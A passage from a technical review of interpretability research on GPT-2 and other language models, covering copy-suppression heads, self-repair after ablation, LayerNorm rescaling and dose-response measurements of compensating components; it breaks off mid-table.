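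The paper doesn't explain this or report whether the simpler circuit scored above or below the full model. The effects of omitting negative heads and helpful heads probably cancelled out, as the 1 and the −1 did in the additive example. The minimality results allow a rough estimate of both effects. Without its negative heads, the 26-head circuit scored 4.07. The simpler circuit lacks another 11 heads (the eight backups and three less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads), and it scored either 3.46 or 3.66. Removing those 11 heads must therefore have lowered the score by between 0.4 and 0.6, bringing it back to almost exactly the full model's level. The loss of induction head 5.9, one of the 11, could easily account for that drop, since removing it alone lowered the score by 0.74 once the negative heads were gone. The discrepancy in the table makes the sizes of these effects uncertain,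 but their directions are clear enough.

On this reading, the 26-head circuit scored worse because it included the main components that oppose the answer but left out some that support it. The simpler circuit left out some of both kinds.

Backup heads make the two circuits even harder to distinguish with the faithfulness test. Both circuits contain all three name movers, so leaving out the backups lowers the simpler circuit's score only a little. Completeness tests do detect the omission. When the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model kept much more of its performance than the simpler circuit did. For example, when the name movers are removed, the full model loses only 5 percent of its logit difference, while the simpler circuit has no heads left to copy the name.

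The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps for both circuits. Adding the 13 heads made the circuit better at predicting the effect of removing the known classes of heads, but its predictions for some small, mixed sets of heads were still about as bad as the simpler circuit's.

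## Attention head 10.7 and copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues examined head 10.7 on ordinary text and found that it lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat, which they call copy suppression. They attribute the head's opposition to the right name in the indirect-object task to this behaviour. The opposition can look like a defect if the head is studied only on that task.

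### The mechanism

Consider the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love" again, because it has already appeared in the text. At the position of "and", the running sum now includes a vector that raises the logit of "love".
2. Head 10.7 uses the running sum to determine where to attend. Its weights match a predicted token to earlier occurrences of the same token, so it attends from "and" back to "love".
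3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", and "war" becomes the likeliest next word.

Without head 10.7, the model continues with "love and love", as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in a post about the paper.

Head 10.7 follows these steps whether or not the repeated word is wrong. In the indirect-object task, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", which appeared earlier, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The more strongly the name movers predict the name, the more 10.7 attends to it, much like the negative head in the three-head model.

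### Tests on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues tested the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely next tokens just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled predictions qualified. In one of them, from a text about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the head suppressed a second "Adobe" where the text continued with "passwords". The sample contains only cases where the head was especially useful, so the 80 percent figure doesn't describe its typical behaviour.

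The head's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of examples. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 85 percent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance is little reason to predict them again. The researchers also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 96 percent of tokens, it would attend most strongly to that same token.

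To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its response only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that response that lowered the same token's logit. They then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect removed)

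Here D is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The result was 76.9 percent, meaning that deleting everything in the head's direct effect except copy suppression changed the predictions about 23 percent as much as deleting the whole direct effect. Most of the head's influence on the model's loss comes through this direct effect.

Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1 percent, while restricting only where it attends gave 95.2 percent, so most of what the account leaves unexplained is in what the head writes. This is probably partly because the head also suppresses related forms of a word. After "Wrap", for example, it may suppress "wrapping" more than "Wrap" itself.

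The 76.9 percent figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained 82 percent when the researchers used the average change in loss instead of KL divergence, but only 45 percent when they ignored the sign of each change so that gains and losses couldn't cancel. Many other late heads also scored above 50 percent on the KL measure, though none as high as 10.7. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the signal for the predicted word, and recovered 25 percent. Allowing for related word forms and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61 percent. The evidence that 10.7 suppresses the words it attends to is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it attends to them.

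### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it gives its predictions a probability of 70 percent. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, while 10.7 makes it less so and has the largest effect of this kind. It also spreads probability over more tokens, as do heads 11.10 and 8.10 to a lesser degree. (The paper also states that removing 10.7 makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts its own measurements and is probably a slip.)

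These results fit the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. But McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that better calibration may be a side effect, and they offer two other explanations for why training produces such heads. Early heads may learn to copy words too freely, which makes it useful for later heads to correct them. Or the negative heads may compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to encode tokens and to compute logits, which tends to make the model repeat the current token. The second explanation can't cover every case, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia family of open models, which use separate matrices.

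### Copy suppression as self-repair

Copy suppression explains why the negative heads oppose the answer less after researchers ablate the name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so there is less to suppress.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the name movers control the negative heads. They replaced the name movers' signal to those heads with the signal from a sentence containing three different names, then measured how much more each negative head attended to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. With the signal replaced, there was almost no difference (0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10, on a scale where a head's total attention is 1).

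They then ablated the name movers and measured how much each later component's direct effect on the logit difference rose. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied 39 percent of the total rise, much more than the negative head's one-seventh share of the self-repair in the three-head model. The total is net, so any component whose direct effect fell makes the other components' shares look larger.

Backup heads supplied much of the rest, and they respond to the name movers in the opposite way. The name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the right name. Without that output, they attend to the name more and copy it.

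The three-step account doesn't fully explain how the name movers' signal works. McDougall and colleagues split the signal into the part that raises the right name's logit and everything else. The second part mattered slightly more to 10.7's attention, although under the account the first part should direct it. The researchers don't know what the second part represents. Removing the first part made little difference to most backup heads. The 39 percent therefore measures how much the negative heads compensate, but it isn't evidence that they do so simply by detecting the predicted name.

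Copy suppression also explains why the two negative heads seemed to back each other up in the minimality tests. If 10.7 is removed, the prediction it would have weakened reaches 11.10 at full strength, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

### Other tasks and models

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 can help or hurt, depending on which word the model is about to copy. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts containing a false statement, so GPT-2 small could either copy the false word or recall the true one. The two heads accounted for about 70 percent of all the attention heads' support for the true word, which they provided by suppressing the false one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Campregher and colleagues found in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025) that strengthening heads of this kind can also suppress correct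 facts, so the heads don't detect falsehood.

The sign of a copy-suppression head's effect can even change on the same task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that copy-suppression heads help with indirect object identification. The model already predicts both names strongly by the time these heads act, and they mainly suppress the name that occurs twice, which is the wrong answer.

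Strongly negative heads seem to be rare, since most attention heads that copy tokens raise those tokens' logits. McDougall and colleagues tested every head in the larger GPT-2 Medium for 10.7's attention pattern, and the two clearest matches were among the three heads that most opposed the right name. In GPT-2 Small E, a version that Stanford researchers trained separately, one head opposed the right name less after the name movers were removed, but it normally attended to both names equally. This head compensates as 10.7 does, but it is unclear whether it uses the same mechanism.

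Heads that sometimes make the prediction worse are much more common. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small do so on more than a quarter of tokens, and 10.7 does so almost as often as it helps. On any narrow task, some heads are therefore likely to work against the answer, even if they are useful on average. A head can also play this role in more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a negative head from the indirect-object task had a similar but weaker effect on questions about the colours of objects.

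Suppression develops early in training. Tigges and colleagues found that it emerged on roughly the same timescale as the name movers, which appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked more closely at this period in three Pythia models and found that they pass through a stage where they prefer the wrong name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name 32 percent of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive.

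| Pythia model | Suppressing head's attention to the repeated name, at the low point | At the end of training | Fall in final logit difference when the head is replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.009 | 0.934 | 2.66 |
| 410M | 0.062 | 0.336 | 1.76 |
| 1B | 0.014 | 0.527 | 1.59 |

To test whether the missing suppression was responsible, Dahiya and Blondin copied only the head's final weights into the early model. This closed between 35 and 68 percent of the gap to the final logit difference, and all three models now preferred the right name on average. The sequence fits the idea that suppression develops to correct excessive copying, although it doesn't show why training produces copying first. Two more GPT-2 models trained at Stanford also developed copying before suppression, but each used a different suppressing head. In both, that head helped with the task, unlike 10.7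 and 11.10 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, so we can't infer a head's role from its position in another training run.

Evidence from newer models is less specific. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on questions and their negated versions. When the 12-billion-parameter model processed a negated question, replacing the outputs of five heads with their outputs on the original question moved the model's preference 21 percent of the way back to the original answer. Doing the same with random heads moved it 2 percent. The five heads therefore help suppress the original answer when the question is negated, but this doesn't show that they suppress copying in general.

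### Whether negative heads belong in a circuit

Leaving heads 10.7 and 11.10 out of the indirect-object circuit raises its logit difference but makes it less like the model, so a search that rewards a high logit difference tends to omit them. When Conmy and colleagues searched for a circuit that maximized the logit difference, they never found the negative heads, no matter how low they set the minimum effect for keeping a connection. A search based on KL divergence found them, but only when it also kept many heads that weren't in the original circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two benchmark scores that differ in the same way, since one rewards overshoot and the other penalizes it.

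Conmy and colleagues think a good search should find negative components, and McDougall and colleagues argue that methods that find only helpful components don't explain the model faithfully. The self-repair results support them. The negative heads supply 39 percent of the compensation when the name movers are removed, so anyone who leaves them out will overestimate how much damage the removal does.

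The argument for leaving copy-suppression heads out is that a circuit should show how the model gets the answer. Head 10.7 suppresses copying on all kinds of text, and without it GPT-2 small's logit difference in favor of the right name would be larger. When Tigges and colleagues analyzed the indirect-object algorithm, they counted a head only if ablating it lowered the logit difference. That rule is reasonable for finding the heads that solve the task, but it includes copy-suppression heads in Pythia's circuit and excludes them from GPT-2 small's, even though they do much the same thing in both models.

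Negative heads lower the full model's logit difference, so the faithfulness of a circuit that deliberately omits them should be measured against the model with the same heads removed. Otherwise, the gain from omitting negative heads can hide the loss from omitting helpful ones, as probably happened with the simpler 13-head circuit.

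## Self-repair on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small model on one kind of sentence, and either the model or the sentence type could be unusual. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family recalled facts. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Later work found that self-repair is also common on ordinary text, but that it is partial and erratic and comes from several sources.

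### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should be followed by "baseball". They applied resample ablation to one whole attention layer or MLP layer at a time and measured the change in the logit of the intact model's top predicted token.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less total damage than removing its direct effect alone should have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. To find out why, the researchers recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased attention layer 20's direct effect in favour of the answer, while the effects of the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers also compensated. In the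 intact model they tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, which the paper calls erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

A toy model in the paper shows why ablation alone can't distinguish these two kinds of compensation. An early component writes u, a later one writes f, and the output is their sum. Under erasure, f is always the negative of what the early component writes, so the output is 0 both before and after the ablation. With a backup, f is 0 normally and u after the ablation, so the output is u both times. The ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although the early component's contribution reaches the output only in the backup case.

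Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. For attention layers past layer 13, it offset less than the full direct effect on average. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers erasing less, so the image of new heads growing fits the earlier layers better.

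### Measuring the repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and recalling facts is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead. They defined the repair of a head as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablation reduces that effect to about zero. If the correct logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation on the logit difference gives the 7/3 found for the main head in the three-head model.

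Ordinary text has no designated wrong answer whose logit could be subtracted, so the measure uses only the logit of the token that actually came next. The researchers first shifted all the logits so that they averaged zero. A helpful head has a negative self-repair value when removing it lowers the logit by more than its direct effect. Later components must then have depended on the head, and Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. For a head that opposes the correct token, a negative value indicates compensation for its removal.

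They also used resample ablation, taking the replacement outputs from unrelated text. The test text came from The Pile, a large collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They ran about a million tokens through the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium, and fewer through other models, such as Llama-7B. A head usually matters on only a few tokens, so most of their averages cover the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. These averages describe the effect of removing a head where it contributes strongly, rather than on a typical token.

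Many heads in the later layers were repaired, across model sizes and families. In Pythia-1B these included heads in the last layer, which is surprising because Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so no attention head or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final normalization step could compensate.

### The LayerNorm route

GPT-2 and Pythia normalize the running sum with LayerNorm. The step that matters here divides the sum by a scale S, which is proportional to the sum's length after subtracting its average. The correct token's logit is therefore proportional to the running sum's push towards that token, divided by S.

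Suppose that ablating a last-layer head changes the scale from S to S′. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects at the original scale, so without any rescaling the new logit would be the old logit plus ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect. Dividing by S′ instead of S multiplies that whole amount by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives their formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

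Subtracting ΔDE as well gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

If the ablation shrinks the running sum, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the final step amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so rescaling makes up for 38 percent of the head's direct effect without any other component changing its output.

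The sum tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions, especially when several predict the same token. Removing one of their outputs shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it.

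Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm repair makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a sign that LayerNorm repair occurs rather than as a precise measurement. They divided the LayerNorm repair on each token by the head's direct effect and capped the result between 0 and 100 percent, because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to average usefully. The cap makes the average hard to interpret. It would also be 30 percent if LayerNorm repaired all of the direct effect on 30 percent of tokens and none of it, or a negative amount, on the rest. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

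Studies of specific tasks have found a smaller role for normalization. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task in GPT-2 XL. The rest of the model recovered 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this 0.97, copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 and all other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. On true-or-false statements, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5 percent of the compensation it checked to rescaling. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scale fixed in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance.

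Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of score. LayerNorm's rescaling multiplies the measured score, so a 2 percent increase adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. LayerNorm can therefore matter a lot for a single logit on ordinary text and much less for the logit differences that most circuit studies use.

LayerNorm also makes the direct effect less certain. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct effects calculated at a fixed scale with the effects of actually subtracting each head's output from the final running sum. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect in GPT-2 small, and zero in a version they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Some of the self-repair measured with the formula is therefore an error in predicting the effect of removing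 a head, rather than a response by later components.

### Anti-erasure neurons

Erasure produces self-repair in a different way. Suppose an early component adds x to the correct logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though the direct effect was x. The 0.7x difference is self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda call this mechanism anti-erasure. Copy suppression in attention heads works the same way, as does the negative head in the three-head model.

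McGrath and colleagues traced erasure to whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda narrowed it to individual neurons, each of which adds its own vector to the layer's output. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer, and examined the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that repaired the most had opposed the correct token in the intact model and opposed it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the correct token, so studying only whole layers would have missed this opposition.

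A few neurons can do much of the repair. Llama-7B's final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet when the researchers ablated head 30.8, on more than 40 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most, the strongest repairing neuron alone made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. But different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so a researcher can't simply add a fixed set of repair neurons to a circuit.

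These neurons are also only part of the MLP response. The researchers estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer change slightly after an ablation, and that these changes largely cancel out. Selecting the neurons that repair the most on each token shows that a few neurons can repair a lot, but it leaves out the many small changes.

Later heads can erase an earlier head's output on ordinary text, without any ablation. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a small model in which six heads in layer 2 together erase about 91 percent of what one head in layer 0 writes. The early head's direct effect is misleading because most of its output is gone before the model computes its logits. When the researchers prevented the later heads from copying the early head's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

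Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern on a much larger scale. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it. Most of this opposition came from MLP layers. When the researchers amplified a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction. Ordinary processing in these models therefore includes the kind of opposition that can stop when the opposed component is ablated. GPT-2 didn't show the pattern, but its self-repair is well documented, so the pattern can't be the only source of self-repair.

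### Partial repair and overcorrection

Self-repair is less regular than averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating the same head in Pythia-410M could trigger almost no repair on one token and repair larger than the head's full direct effect on another. In the second case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, including one with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change after ablation.

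Overcorrection can also show up in averages over a narrow task. Gupta and colleagues ablated name-retrieving heads in six Pythia models, aiming to remove a similar direct contribution from each. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs, so these heads couldn't compensate. In the table, a negative fall means the logit difference rose.

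| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing heads that supported the right name slightly increased the model's preference for it. These heads did matter, since removing them clearly reduced that preference when the other heads couldn't respond (last column). The larger models recovered less, partly because they had less suppression to lift. Copy-suppression heads lowered the intact logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Self-repair may therefore distort ablation results less in larger models, but this evidence comes from a single task.

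### Sorting important components from unimportant ones

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair needn't ruin the search for circuits. Researchers only have to decide whether each component is important enough to include, which doesn't require knowing its exact effect. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if repair hides much of their effect.

Selecting heads by ablation works when the differences between their contributions are large and repair is fairly even. Suppose a search keeps every head whose ablation lowers the score by at least 0.1, and repair hides 70 percent of each head's effect. Ablating a head that contributes 2 still lowers the score by 0.6, so the search keeps it. Ablating a head that contributes 0.3 lowers the score by only 0.09, so the search wrongly discards it. Uneven repair can also reverse the ranking of heads. Ablating a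 head that contributes 1 but is 95 percent repaired lowers the score by 0.05, less than ablating an unrepaired head that contributes 0.15.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components are a problem, and that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts. The second exception is serious because circuit studies nearly always use such prompts, while their evidence that repair is partial comes from averages over ordinary text. On the indirect-object task, removing all three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5 percent, and removing the retrieval heads improved the scores of three Pythia models. An ablation-based search could therefore classify these groups of heads as unnecessary.

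Checking direct effects as well would identify the name movers, since they write the answer straight to the output. It would miss heads that work mainly by influencing later heads, and it would overrate heads whose output later components erase.

The argument also covers only the components that are repaired, not those that repair them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, in the intact model, a completely inactive backup can have the same output as a useless component, the same effect when ablated alone, and the same influence on the result when its output changes slightly. No ranking based only on those measurements can distinguish the two, however heavy-tailed the distribution of importance is.

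### The iterative inference hypothesis

It isn't obvious why a model would learn to compensate for ablations, which never happen in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour models that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers make small improvements to a running guess about the next token, rather than each carrying out one fixed step of a long procedure.

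Self-repair would then be a side effect. Suppose several heads in different layers can all copy a name. The earliest one copies it and writes a signal that the name has been copied, so the later heads do little. If researchers ablate the earliest head, that signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead.

The backup name movers fit this account fairly well. They sometimes copy names on ordinary text, even when nothing has been ablated. They also began copying names on the indirect-object task when researchers gave them the running sum that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also fed some heads their own output as extra input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as expected if its output signals that the work is complete. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

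There is also evidence that some computations aren't iterative. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit carry out one step in a sequence rather than one of many improvements to the same guess. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the measured benefit, depending on the model. Induction therefore often continues without its main heads, but other induction heads might already have been active, in which case the result reflects spare capacity rather than self-repair.

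The hypothesis may describe late layers better than early ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the outputs of later layers, which suggests that those layers build on one another. Layers in the second half affected one another much less but still mattered for the current prediction, so they seem to refine it largely independently. This supports the idea of gradual refinement but fits less well with the explanation of self-repair, which requires later layers to respond when an earlier one is missing. The result could still be compatible with self-repair, because a small change in a layer's whole output can have a large effect on one logit.

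Some later work uses self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. One example is *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies models for tabular data. This evidence is weak because self-repair can have other causes. LayerNorm, for example, can produce it without any later component detecting unfinished work. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism explains self-repair, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes this conclusion.

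## Whether the compensation exists before the ablation

A component that compensates for an ablation may have been idle beforehand, like the backup head B in the three-head model, or may already have been opposing the ablated component, like the negative head N. Ordinary ablation experiments cannot easily distinguish these two cases because they only compare the model before and after the ablation.

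*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October 2026 paper by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, argues that apparent self-repair is usually constant opposition to a signal, which eases when the ablation removes that signal. To test this, the researchers weakened a signal in steps instead of removing it all at once. A component that switches on to compensate should stay at its normal level until the signal is weak enough, whereas one that responds in proportion to the signal should change steadily from the first step.

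### The dose axis

The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit across spellings of the right answer, such as "True" and "true", minus the average across spellings of the wrong answer. They kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

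In each model, one or two "core" neurons account for much of the verdict. A neuron's activation is the number that multiplies the fixed vector it adds to the running sum. Replacing the core neurons' activations with the ones they have on the partner statement cut the score by 53 to 57 percent.

Suppose that a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint m is 3, which favours neither answer. The contrast Δ is the partner's value minus the original one, or −4. The dose of any activation v is then

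λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The original activation of 5 has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the partner's activation of 1 has a dose of −1. An activation of 4 has a dose of +½, so the signal is half as strong as usual. At doses below −1, the neuron signals the opposite answer more strongly than it does on the partner statement.

Every ablation of the neuron also sets v to some value, so each ablation has a dose too. In this example, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −1.5, which more than reverses the signal. On the false partner the contrast has the opposite sign, so the dose is +1.5, and zeroing the neuron strengthens the signal the researchers wanted to remove.

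Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal, but its effect also depends on the pair. The table adds a second invented pair and uses an assumed average activation of 2.8 for the neuron.

| Activation on the true and false statements | Midpoint | Dose of zero ablation on the true statement | Dose of mean ablation on the true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| 3.4 and 3.0 | 3.2 | −16 | −2 |

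The doses are larger for the second pair because the formula divides by the contrast, which is small. In the real data, the dose from mean ablation averaged near 0 but reached 5.1 in magnitude on individual pairs. When resampling from the same task, the dose depends on which statement is drawn. It is near +1 if the statement has the same answer, which changes little, and near −1 if it has the opposite answer, which reverses the signal. Uncontrolled doses could help explain why self-repair looks so noisy from prompt to prompt, although the researchers didn't test this on ordinary text.

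### Counterweights and relays

The researchers then measured how later directions responded to the core. A direction is the fixed vector written by one neuron, or by a similarly small part of an attention head or MLP layer. They held the core at a chosen dose and replaced the direction's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement when the core there is at the mirror-image dose. The direction's contribution, E, is how much this replacement lowers the score. E is positive if the direction supports the right answer, and unlike a direct effect, it includes any influence through later components.

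The paper proposes that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less when the core's signal is stronger. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on some of the core's signal.

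The table applies the formula to a counterweight in Mistral (layer 31, neuron 8773; own = −0.393, γ = −0.398) and a relay in Qwen (layer 27, neuron 15192; own = 0.149, γ = 0.049).

| Dose of the core | Counterweight's contribution | Relay's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.791 | 0.198 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.393 | 0.149 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | 0.005 | 0.100 |

The measurements for the counterweight were close to this line. At the normal dose, its contribution was −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones. At a dose of −1, it was 0.02 and 0.05. Removing the core's signal exactly would raise the contribution by 0.398, which would count as self-repair in an ablation study. But the neuron opposes the right answer both before and after the removal, and no component has switched on.

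A counterweight opposes the core's signal but doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer. Neuron 4907 in Mistral's layer 24 has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. These almost cancel at the normal dose, so the neuron contributes about 0.002 in the intact model. Its contribution rises to 0.095 once the core's signal is gone, so it looks like a backup when judged by its contribution alone.

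The same would be true of head B in the three-head model if it took over gradually. Suppose B wrote 2(1 − λ) as P's output fell from its normal level to zero. B would then fit the law perfectly, with an own term of 2 and a slope of −2, but would contribute nothing in the intact model. A good fit is evidence against a sudden switch, but to show that a component was already opposing the answer before the ablation, researchers must also measure its contribution at the normal dose.

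### The evidence from true and false statements

The researchers chose candidates from the weights alone, keeping directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". The core could influence 81 of them. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Because the researchers selected directions with readable outputs, the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the rest of the model.

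The paper describes the 68 directions as obeying the law, but the test they passed only checked for a nonzero slope. The evidence that the responses are straight comes from a separate check. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 percent of the variation in Mistral, 80 percent in Gemma, and about 90 percent in Qwen and Llama. The typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range. To get these results, the researchers had to give each direction one own term for true statements and another for false ones. With a single own term, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using averages.

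Since the new doses lie between the fitted ones, any smooth curve should predict the responses to them fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the responses bend a little, though allowing for this hardly changed the estimated slopes. The check does support a gradual response that begins as soon as the core's signal weakens.

The line also holds only within the natural range, from +1 to −1. Past −1 most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions kept following their lines. This limits what the law can explain about ordinary ablations, since some of them fall well outside that range.

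If the slopes come from the trained model and not from the experiment, there should be some trace of them in the weights. The researchers compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that each direction reads from the running sum. Directions with closer matches had larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. The match can't distinguish counterweights from relays, because it ignores sign. It also correlates about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the intact model, so it is better evidence of a connection between the core and the direction than of the slope in particular. The main counterweights responded similarly in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning probably didn't create them.

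### Seven heads in the indirect-object circuit

For GPT-2 small, the researchers paired each indirect-object prompt with a copy in which the two names were swapped. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and examined the published circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the only circuit heads these name movers can influence.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences containing three different names. They measured how much each head helped the full model, then repeated the measurement with all three name movers ablated. The last column below shows the change for comparison. A positive number means that the head became more helpful or less harmful. A dash means that they gave no figure, except for 10.0, where it means that the head was one of those ablated.

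| Head | Role | Slope γ | Obeys the law | Change after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | −0.886 | Yes | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes | +0.26 |
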